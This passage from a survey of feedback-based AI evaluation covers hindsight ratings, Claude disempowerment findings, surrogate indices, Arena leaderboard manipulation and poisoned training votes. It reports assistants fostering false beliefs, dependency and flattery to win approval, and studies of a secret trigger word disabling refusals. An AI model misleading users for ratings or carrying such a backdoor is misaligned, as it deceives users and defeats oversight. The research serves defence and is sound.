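A developer who had only the immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. Immediate ratings correlated with the true value of the decision for the assistant trained with hindsight, but showed no significant correlation for the other. They therefore seem to be more informative when training doesn't reward the assistant for misleading users.

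The study tested hindsight in an easy case. Participants picked from a few fixed questions, read answers written in advance, and had a requirement that was either met or not. Those who didn't buy anything got no further information, so their second rating couldn't reflect whether the assistant had put them off a suitable product. By contrast, the results of advice about a café may take a year to appear and depend on much besides the advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

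### Approval and regret among Claude's users

Real users also seem to approve of some conversations they later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will give someone false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. A Claude model classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

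To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of risk. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the advice or adopted Claude's value judgement. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

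False beliefs were the exception. Users who had apparently adopted them still gave above-average ratings, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret. Asking those users again later would not have helped, because they still didn't know anything was wrong.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers compared different conversations, not the same person's votes at two times. The signs of harmful action often included expressions of regret, so that category partly selected for low ratings. Similarly, one sign that someone had adopted a false belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which is also praise. Users who regretted something but never told Claude don't appear in the figures. The study is good evidence that developers can't rely on votes to detect these conversations, but it doesn't show how many users change their minds.

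Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would discourage such replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. The share of harmful replies among those selected changed little as the number of replies to choose from increased. Raw votes might have done worse, but a developer who wants fewer of these replies would need to reward something else as well.

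### Predicting long-term outcomes from early signals

A developer can't wait six months to judge every new version. One solution is a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from early signals. The developer uses data on past users to learn how their early signals S and background X relate to a later outcome Y:

$$\mu(S, X) = E[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

The developer then runs a short A/B test and compares the average prediction μ for the two versions. For example, suppose 60% of past users who gave a thumbs-up in their first week later said the assistant had left them better off, compared with 30% of the rest. If a new version raises the share who give a thumbs-up from 50% to 60%, then μ, the predicted share who will later say they are better off, rises from 45% to 48%.

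The key assumption is that a version affects the outcome only through the early signals. In the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), where A is the version a user was assigned, this is

$$A \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Among people with the same signals and background, the version they used must not help predict the outcome. The relationship between signals and outcome must also be the same for past users as for the people in the test.

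Optimising the signal can break this assumption. If the new version got its extra thumbs-ups by inventing flight bookings, perhaps only 10% of the extra approvers would end up better off. The true share would then fall to 43%, even though the index predicted a rise. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

A hidden cause can have the same effect. People with plenty of free time may use an assistant more in the first week and also stay with it longer. Past data would then exaggerate how many users a developer could keep by encouraging everyone to use the assistant more in the first week. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this problem remains even when a change affects the later outcome only through the early signals.

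For ordinary product changes, early signals usually point in the right direction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought early and long-term effects rarely had opposite signs. It cites an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The simplest index is the early value of the long-term measure, which is often hard to beat but isn't always enough. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index matched the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month, while choosing whom to target by revenue in the first six months did not detectably beat existing practice.

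That record may not carry over to a model trained directly on the early signal. One of the experts gave the example of a team that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and starts sending a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 goes up because of the notification, and it no longer predicts engagement on day 60. There is also less evidence about harmful changes than about good ones, because platforms tend to stop obviously bad experiments early.

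At Meta, users who gave more hearts were slightly more likely to return, but even a perfect prediction of retention would not measure value. Dependent users also return, and a retention measure would count that as success. In the most severe cases of dependency that Sharma and colleagues found, users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and kept coming back after saying they would manage alone.

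### Engagement and considered preference

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it to be kind, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host can't tell from how much the guest ate whether they want a refill.

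Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item, such as a video or a post, there is a probability p that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides. It wants to continue with probability q after each item, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. If a wanted item is worth v on average and the time it takes is worth W, then a visit has an average length and net benefit of

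$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{W\,p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula comes from the items the user wanted, and the second from those consumed on impulse afterwards. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Platform | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
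| With more worthwhile items | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| With more tempting items | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| With still more tempting items | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

An A/B test that measured the length of visits would rate the second and third platforms equally. On the third, the thoughtful self expects to lose by visiting and stays away, so engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero. This matches the familiar pattern of users who spend hours a day on a site and then delete their accounts. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the platform only wants to make users happy, so the harm comes from misreading behaviour, not from greed.

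Field experiments on social media are consistent with this. Sigerson and colleagues describe one in which Facebook stopped applying several quality checks, including those against clickbait, when ranking posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube instead lowered the ranking of videos it had classified as "trashy" or tabloid in style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was above the comparison group's.

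Neither experiment asked users what they wanted on reflection, so lower activity after two years is only indirect evidence that they were worse off. But the results show that engagement over a month can mislead even a company that cares only about engagement. Sigerson and colleagues name content quality as one of the few areas where such reversals are more common, and of those areas it is the closest to what an AI developer changes when training a model on users' reactions.

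### Users who leave

The average score can change even when no user changes their opinion. Suppose an assistant has 700 fans, 90% of whom approve of its answers, and 300 critics, 40% of whom approve. Average approval is 75%. If 200 of the critics leave, average approval rises to 84%.

The departures can even hide a decline. Say an update lowers approval to 88% among fans and 35% among critics. If $w_g$ is a group's share of users and $a_g$ its approval, the change in the average is

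$$\sum_g (w_g^{\text{new}} - w_g^{\text{old}})\,a_g^{\text{old}} + \sum_g w_g^{\text{new}}\,(a_g^{\text{new}} - a_g^{\text{old}})$$

The first sum is the effect of who left, which adds 8.8 points here. The second is the effect of changed opinions, which subtracts 2.4 points. Average approval therefore rises from 75% to 81%, although both groups like the new version less. Comparing the same people's approval before and after would reveal the decline, but only among those who stayed. To learn why the others left, the developer has to ask them.

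These effects are hard to separate. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of user-rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude might have changed, or users might have become more willing to confide in it. Better models might also have prompted fewer complaints about simple failures, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics.

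Short A/B tests include too many of the most active users and miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test. Someone who used an assistant twice, disliked it and stayed away for a month has no effect on the result of a test run during that month.

Users' preferences also change without the system's influence. For example, a beginner who learns to program may no longer want every line explained. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a system's influence as the difference between how someone's preferences develop with it and how they would have developed had it done nothing. Researchers can estimate this difference by comparing users with a randomised control group. If the share of people who prefer praise to criticism rises from 40% to 50% without the assistant and from 40% to 65% with it, the assistant accounts for 15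 of the 25 percentage points.

### Which self should decide

Measuring a system's influence on a user doesn't settle whether that influence was good. If a person wants one thing before using the system and another afterwards, someone has to choose which wishes the score should reflect. Carroll and colleagues consider several ways to choose and find that each works badly in at least one case.

Counting people's initial wishes seems to protect them from manipulation, but it can also harm them. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that serves his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would come to hate it. Such an assistant would also hold people to views they had good reasons to give up, such as a therapy patient's belief in his own unhealthy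 habits of thought.

Scoring outputs by what the user wants at each moment accounts for changes of mind, but it also rewards a system for causing them. For example, a user named Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100 by his current standards, but it converts him, so each later one scores +100 by his new standards. The total is positive by the third, so over any longer period the system's best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Planning less far ahead would prevent this, but it would make other problems worse, such as clickbait, which pleases users at first and disappoints them later. Only a system that plans far enough ahead to count the disappointment has a reason to avoid clickbait.

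Judging everything by the later self's wishes lets people learn from experience. In another case, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and being truly satisfied. By then she approves of everything the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the start.

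Hindsight feedback also relies on the user's later self. This worked in the shopping experiment because the customer still wanted an 8K screen after the purchase. It would fail for Bob, and probably for the Claude users who rated conversations highly after apparently adopting false beliefs. A developer who fixes the first gap by asking for feedback later can therefore make the second one worse.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule. It allows a policy π only if every version of the person, with preferences θ, expects to do at least as well under it as under a policy of doing nothing:

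$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

A tutor could pass this test if the pupil values the lessons both before and after taking them. But in Bob's case the only policy that passes is to do nothing, and many useful services would fail because some possible version of the user objects to them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all and conclude that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

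They also point out that good influence can produce the same ratings. A girl who hates her first piano lesson and later loves playing has the same pattern of ratings as Bob. The difference is that Bob came to believe false things, which can't be detected from his ratings alone. It seems best to judge such cases by accuracy, and to treat a disagreement between someone's earlier and later ratings as a reason for people to review what the system did.

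### Asking later, asking first and keeping a control group

Delayed surveys are the most direct remedy for the first gap. The delay has to suit the request, so an assistant might ask about a flight after the departure date and about a business plan after a year. The survey should go to a random sample of users, including those who have stopped using the assistant. Recording what the user wanted at the start and later asking whether the advice achieved it also helps, because the advice is then judged partly by the user's original goals. But people forget what an assistant told them, and they can't report consequences they never noticed.

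A long-running control group keeps the old version for months while everyone else gets the new one. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. Even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate index works, but they need many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference when approval is about 75%, a developer needs roughly 7,400 survey replies from each group. If one person in ten answers, the control group must include 74,000 people, some of whom may be missing a real improvement.

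The comparison also gets harder to interpret over time. If the developer keeps updating the new version, the test measures the updates' combined effect and can't show which one did the harm. If more critics leave one group than the other, the remaining users are no longer comparable, so the developer has to follow up everyone originally assigned to each group. For a model trained on votes, a control group still seems worth the trouble. OpenAI partly blamed short-term feedback for the GPT-4o update, and a two-week test would also have relied on short-term feedback.

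A developer can also ask users what they want the system to optimise. A user might choose shorter conversations, or ask the assistant to question her business plans even when she sounds excited. These answers reflect what users want when they stop to think, which engagement doesn't capture. Even a few answers can help a lot, because the developer can use them to learn which kinds of content people consume but don't value, and rely less on engagement for those.

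Stated goals have the same problem as in Derek's case, because people can be wrong about what will suit them. Users must therefore be able to change their goals. Asking them again at intervals doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the system has already changed what someone wants, their new answer will reflect that change. Alice's instruction is also useless if she can cancel it as soon as she is hungry. One compromise is to let her cancel it at any time but have the change take effect the next day. She would keep the final say, and the assistant would gain nothing by pressing her to cancel at dinner time.

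## Manipulation by voters and model providers

Some voters may be dishonest, unlike a traveller who sincerely but mistakenly praises an assistant for a false booking. Someone who works for an AI company might vote for its model regardless of the answers, and the company can choose which of its test results to publish. Manipulation is best documented for public leaderboards, because researchers can download past votes, add false ones and recompute the ranking without affecting the live site.

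### How a third model can change the winner

Leaderboards that use the Bradley-Terry model have the well-known weaknesses of the Borda count, because the two methods produce the same ranking when every pair of models is compared equally often. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

Suppose six of ten voters prefer model B to model A, so B wins by 6 points to 4. Then someone adds model C. Four voters rank the models A, C, B, and six rank them B, A, C. First place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, so A gets 14 points, B 12 and C 4. A now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B, and all ten rank C below A.

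The Bradley-Terry model gives the same order. If these ten people judge every pair, A always beats C, while B beats C only 60% of the time. A's wins over C raise its fitted strength enough to give it a 58% chance of beating B, although it actually wins only 40% of those contests.

The same ballots could also come from dishonest voters. Suppose A's four supporters really think B is better than C. If they voted honestly, B would beat A by 16 points to 14. Ranking C above B instead takes four points from B, so A wins.

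### Three attacks on a leaderboard

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tactics work on real data by simulating three attacks with about 100,000 votes on 55 models from Arena. In strategic voting, people vote dishonestly to help a chosen model, even in contests where it doesn't appear. In strategic nomination, someone adds models whose results lower the chosen model's rivals in the ranking, as C did to B. In strategic prompting, people ask only the kinds of question the chosen model answers well.

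| Attack | What the attacker adds | Largest rise | How common large rises were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, with the best choice calculated each time | Up to 10,000 false votes | 20 places | 23 models rose more than ten places |
| Voting, with a simple rule | Up to 10,000 false votes | 15 places | 21 models rose more than ten places |
| Nomination | Ten copies of another model | 15 places | Most rises were one to seven places |
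| Prompting | Up to 10,000 contests in one language | 15 places | Average rises were smaller |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places | 9 models rose more than ten places |

The rise of 45 places is not typical, since only nine models rose more than ten places in that test. Ten thousand votes is also a tenth of the whole dataset. But many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes. Models just below a cluster of rivals were the easiest to move up, because a few extra points took them past several at once.

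Nomination doesn't require any false votes. One model rose from 19th place to 4th after the researchers added ten copies of another model that helped its ranking. They assumed that the copies would perform exactly like the original and that the site would accept all ten.

Prompting is the hardest of the three to call cheating, because every vote can be sincere. Reka Core, a model from a small AI company, rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added contests in Hungarian. Someone who really works in Hungarian would have the same effect on the ranking, only more slowly. A site could look for a sudden surge of Hungarian, but less obvious categories also worked. Sorting prompts by whether they involved creativity, mathematics, complexity or specialist knowledge produced rises of up to 14 places.

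These results apply most directly to Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which have about as many votes as the dataset. The text leaderboard has more than 5 million. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total, so at 5 million votes, a 10% share would be 500,000 votes and a 2% share would be 100,000. These figures are rough because they only tested datasets from a quarter to twice the size of the original, and made the larger ones by resampling the same votes. For ethical reasons, they didn't try any attack on a live leaderboard.

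### How many votes it takes

The number of votes needed for strategic voting to work depends heavily on which contests the attacker can use. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the chosen model appears. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes, while raising the 129th-ranked model by four places took 381.

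The attack takes more effort than these numbers suggest. The site picks the models, so the attacker has to submit many prompts before the target model appears. Huang and colleagues count each of these prompts as an interaction, and moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 206,000 interactions. If the site limited each account's activity, the attacker would have to spread them over many accounts.

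*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack that rigs votes in every contest, including those between other models. Because the scores are fitted jointly, a vote between two other models can still change the chosen model's rank. With 20,000 false votes, an attacker who rigged only the chosen model's contests raised it by an average of four places, while one who rigged every contest raised it by about ten. The model rose five or six places even when it appeared in none of the new contests.

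The paper's abstract says that "hundreds" of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but the main simulations used 20,000, about 1.2% of the total. In several of these simulations, the average rise was from 92nd place to 82nd, which few buyers would notice. Adding 100,000 ordinary votes to the false ones reduced the rise by only about one place.

### Recognising anonymous models

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so strategic voters have to recognise a model from its answer. Huang and colleagues identified most models with more than 95% accuracy, using simple classifiers based on word counts. They trained a separate classifier for each prompt and model, so an attacker would have to reuse prompts, which a site can detect.

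Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a small language model to score how closely an answer resembles those of a chosen model, a method that doesn't depend on known prompts. To make the training harder, they built imitations of the chosen model and had the small model learn to tell them from the original. They then tested it on pairs of answers to new questions, with one answer in each pair from the chosen model.

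| Chosen model | Correct with InterPol | Correct with word counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 89% |

Guessing would be right half the time. InterPol did almost as well when given only the answers, without the questions, which suggests that it relies on a model's style and not on how well the answer fits the question. This makes anonymity hard to protect, because a model's style appears in everything it writes. However, unlike most real contests, the pairs always included the chosen model.

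Better recognition reduced the effort needed for an attack less than these accuracy figures suggest. In simulations based on about 140,000 contests, Cho and Kim needed 19% fewer interactions on average with InterPol than with existing methods. Raising OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first took 22,200 interactions with InterPol, the same number as with word counts. Voting against the leading rivals as well as for o3 made a much bigger difference, since the same rise took 45,800 interactions without those extra votes. Cho and Kim warn that their numbers indicate relative risk, not the effort needed to attack a real site.

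The results of Fleisig and colleagues also depend on voters recognizing the models, since their simulated voters knew which models they were judging. In a separate test, the researchers could identify most open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with over 80% precision, but OpenAI's models with only 40% to 50%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their voting results therefore probably overstate how much an attacker could help or hurt a closed model.

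Nobody has shown that such an attack has happened on Arena. Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues in January 2025 that they weren't aware of any attempts, but this is weak evidence because a careful attacker would try to vote like everyone else. The simulated costs for an undefended leaderboard don't apply directly to Arena, which already had bot detection and limits on use and was adding logins.

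### Changing how the ranking counts votes

Fleisig and colleagues propose a different defence for each attack. Against nomination, they suggest refusing large batches of similar models and giving low places less influence on the score. The Pacific island state of Nauru uses a version of the Borda count that does this, in which first place is worth 1 point, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3. In the example with ten voters, A would get

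$$4 \times 1 + 6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 7$$

while B would get

$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 6 \times 1 \approx 7.33$$

and B would win, as it did before C was added. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies of elections in the Pacific which found that strategic voting and nomination work in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count, but seem far less effective in Nauru.

Voters on a leaderboard don't rank all the models, so the researchers adapted the rule by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest rise from nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average rise grew slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Applying the rule at full strength raised the average to 4.39 places. The adapted rule therefore limits extreme cases but doesn't prevent small gains, which can decide which model comes first.

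One suggested defense against manipulation through prompts is to sort them into groups and give each group equal weight, so that a flood of Hungarian questions can't dominate the ranking. If Hungarian counted as much as English, though, the ranking would be less useful to most buyers, and a few hundred votes in a small group could have a large effect. Weighting each language by its normal share of use would avoid these problems, but someone would have to decide what that share is.

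They suggest countering strategic voting by looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, and by stopping people from viewing many contests without voting. Min and colleagues tested a simpler filter that discards surprising votes, such as a win for a much weaker model. With the filter at its strictest setting, the model being promoted still rose by six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes when the weaker model gave the better answer.

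### Publishing the best of many variants

A model provider can raise its score without any false votes by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased models on Arena from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena.

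Publishing only the best of several results inflates a score because each score is partly luck. Suppose a company submits 27 identical models and each gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Each score would typically be off by about 11 points, and the highest of the 27 would be about 22 points too high on average. The company would seem to have a better model than a rival that submitted just one equally good model.

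Variants usually aren't identical, so the highest score also reflects real differences between them. Arena argues in its reply that helping companies find their best model is good, and that any substantial gain must come from a better model. This is reasonable, but the best variant for Arena's voters may not be the best for other users, and a provider that tests 27 variants can fit its model to those voters much more closely than one that tests a single variant.

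The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That is plausible if scores vary only by luck, since a rough calculation for 50 identical models gives about 14 points, and ties would lower that figure.

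Singh and colleagues also ran a live test, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Arena is right, since each interval was about 20 points either way and two identical models can easily end up 17 points apart. Singh and colleagues are also right, because a provider that is free to publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

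A second test used two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Submitting different versions is closer to what a real provider would do, and the 38-point gap is a little more than chance would usually produce. Still, two pairs of models are too few to show how much a typical provider gains.

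Arena also argues that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive, since the new votes don't favour a model that was merely lucky. How fast it disappears depends on whether the old votes still count. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release, a score inflated by 11 points and 2,000 new votes, pooling all the votes leaves the score inflated by about 6.6 points. Using only the new votes would remove the inflation but widen the confidence interval.

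A score can also be accurate for a model that nobody can use. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which puzzled users, who found it worse than lower-ranked models. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". If so, more votes wouldn't have corrected the ranking, because they would have gone to the same version.

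Testing many variants also gives a provider more of the voters' prompts, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with real voters. But it does suggest that a company could improve its ranking by learning what Arena's users tend to ask.

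### Arena's current rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows any provider to test several variants of an unreleased model if the site has capacity. Each variant gets its own anonymous label. Arena tests it until its score is stable, unless the provider withdraws it first. Arena then gives the provider the results privately and removes the variant. Providers can't stop tests of models that are already public, and Arena publishes those scores whatever they are.

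Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to about three variants at a time. Arena's rules include neither measure, so a company can still test 20 variants and leave 19 of the scores unpublished. Arena did adopt another of their proposals and now keeps a public list of retired models.

Arena labels a model preliminary when it is released after anonymous testing, but doesn't say how many new votes the model needs before the label is removed. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to keep such a label until a model received 2,000 new votes, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers more models, but readers can't tell how much a model's score still reflects luck in the early votes when the label is removed.

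The rules are stricter about swapping models. A provider that wants a score at launch, before its model is available elsewhere, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can run the test again. This addresses the problem Maverick raised, but only if someone notices the difference.

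### Fragile rankings and small gaps

A tiny change in the votes can alter a ranking even if everyone involved is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model came first on Arena.

This result shows that the top two models were practically tied. It isn't evidence of fraud. The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would matter most, and removing three votes at random would almost never change the winner. Suppose a model has 2,000 contests against equally strong opponents. Removing one of its wins lowers its rating by about 0.17 points, so removing three wipes out a half-point lead. A half-point lead means voters would choose the leader over the runner-up 50.1% of the time, which is too small a difference to matter to a buyer.

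Even without cheating, a model's rank can shift by a few places depending on which other models are included. Fleisig and colleagues compared rankings with and without each family of models, such as all the Claude models, and found that other models moved by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of contests at random accounted for only some of these shifts. A new release can therefore change the order of two older models from other families.

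A gap between two models' scores is good evidence of a difference in quality only if it is larger than all these effects combined. If each score has a margin of error of 6 points either way, the difference between them has a margin of about 8.5 points. Selecting the best of many variants might add 10 or so points to one of the scores. A 15-point lead could therefore be mostly chance and selection, and even a real lead of that size would mean winning only 52% of contests. It seems sensible for buyers to treat such models as equal and choose by price, speed or a test on their own tasks.

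Fraud is easier when a ranking is fragile. When two models are almost tied, a few false votes can decide which one can advertise first place. If the leaderboard listed such models as an unordered group, much of the reward for cheating at the top would disappear.

### False votes in training data

False votes can mislead people who read a leaderboard and, if the same votes are used as training data, change a model's answers. A campaign of false votes that got past Arena's filters could also affect its router and its automatic rankings, which rely on the same voters. Fleisig and colleagues add that prompts chosen to favour one model can bias later tests if developers reuse them to evaluate new models.

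*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested what one dishonest user could do to a model that learns from votes. The user could only write prompts and vote on the replies. After training on these votes, the model was more likely to repeat the user's false claims in ordinary conversations with other people. The attack planted made-up facts, fake financial news and insecure coding patterns. A user who can steer what the model writes and then approve it can teach it something quite specific, even though a thumbs-up seems to contain almost no information.

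*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) measured how much false feedback an attack needs, although its attacker was a dishonest annotator, not an ordinary user. The attacker tried to make a secret word switch off a model's refusals. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful replies from 75% to 44% when the word was present. The attacker had to corrupt about 5% for the fault to carry over to the chat model. In a set of 40,000 comparisons, that would be 200 and 2,000 respectively.

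A popular product would be harder to attack in some ways. If a developer trains on a million votes, controlling 0.5% of them would take 5,000 votes, and controlling 5% would take 50,000. Developers also filter conversations and combine votes with other rewards, and an attacker can't know which votes will end up in training. A false thumbs-up also has less influence in a system that relies mainly on paid annotators' judgements, as with Meta's chat characters, than in one that trains on votes directly.

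An attacker's share of all votes can understate their influence on a rare topic, because votes on other topics have little effect on it. If 30 honest users vote on answers about a small company and an attacker adds 100 false votes, the attacker has cast 77% of the votes on that subject. The total number of votes and the model's average score would hardly change. Training only on the best-rated conversations can increase the attacker's influence, as it did for a small group of simulated users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

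## Scoring rules that resist dishonest feedback

A developer can change the rule that turns votes into a score instead of trying to catch every dishonest voter. Researchers have proposed rules that weight raters by their record, require agreement between opposing groups, reward honest reports, or replace averages with medians.

### Estimating who is accurate

Suppose a developer knows that a rater is right with probability a, for good and bad answers alike. If raters make their errors independently, the best weight for this rater's vote is

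$$w = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who tosses a coin gets 0. When the 90% rater disagrees with three 60% raters, she is still right 73% of the time, assuming good and bad answers are equally common.

Developers rarely know how accurate each rater is. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the right answers and the raters' accuracy together. The method starts with a guess at each answer, such as the majority's verdict. It estimates each rater's error rates against those guesses, updates the guesses by reweighting the votes according to the error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

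This can work without an answer key because accurate raters agree with one another more often. For two raters i and j who agree on a share A of the answers,

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Suppose Ann and Bea agree 74% of the time, Ann and Cal 58%, and Bea and Cal 56%. If all three do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for Ann, 80% for Bea and 60% for Cal. A lone liar does little harm. Someone who votes at random gets a weight near zero, and someone who usually votes the wrong way gets a negative weight, so their votes still provide useful information.

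Fake identities defeat the method because their votes aren't independent. Suppose three honest raters are each right 80% of the time, and an attacker adds three accounts that always vote together, without regard to quality. Any two honest raters agree only 68% of the time, so the method's best-fitting estimates are that the fake accounts are always right and the honest raters are no better than chance.

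### Records and reputations

A developer who can check some votes later can keep a record for each rater. The Beta reputation system scores raters with the same Bayesian average used for outputs, so a rater with r confirmed votes and s refuted ones scores (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A patient attacker can exploit this by first casting 98 correct votes on easy questions, which raises the score to 0.99. One lie then lowers it only to 0.98, so the next lie counts almost in full. Counting each refuted vote ten times would lower the score to 0.90, but it would punish honest mistakes just as heavily.

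Reputation can also pass from one participant to another. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, describe a method for reducing downloads of fake files in file-sharing networks. Each participant i divides its trust among those who have served it well, giving a share $c_{ij}$ to j. The score of j is then

$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

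where p spreads a fixed share a of all trust among participants chosen in advance. An AI developer could choose its own auditors, who would pass trust to reliable voters, who would pass it on to others.

Trust from a dishonest voter counts for little unless trusted people vouch for him. But once he has earned some trust, he can raise his own score by passing all of it to a fake account that passes it straight back. With a = 0.2, each round trip returns 64% of the trust, so his score rises to about 2.8 times what it was when he passed his trust to people who never returned any. Adding more fake accounts doesn't raise his own score further, because the trust entering the group from outside stays the same.

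*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation rule is immune to fake identities. A symmetric rule scores accounts using only the pattern of links between them and treats none as special in advance. An attacker can build a fake copy of the entire community, with one of his accounts in the position of its most trusted member. Because the copy has the same pattern of links, a symmetric rule must give that account the same score as the real member.

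Rules that measure trust from a chosen starting point can be immune to fake accounts, and Cheng and Friedman give conditions for this. One approach treats trust as a flow through pipes of limited capacity. If honest users have passed three units of trust to an attacker, the attacker's thousand fake accounts can pass on only those three units in total. A starting point alone isn't enough, since EigenTrust has one and a single fake account still nearly tripled an attacker's score. A flow rule is also hard to apply to a chatbot because its users don't normally vouch for each other. A developer could infer links between users from similar votes, but an attacker can imitate those votes.

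### Making raters earn their influence

In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami accept that some fake accounts will get in, so they limit the damage these accounts can do. Their 2008 letter cites a market for paid votes on the news site Digg.

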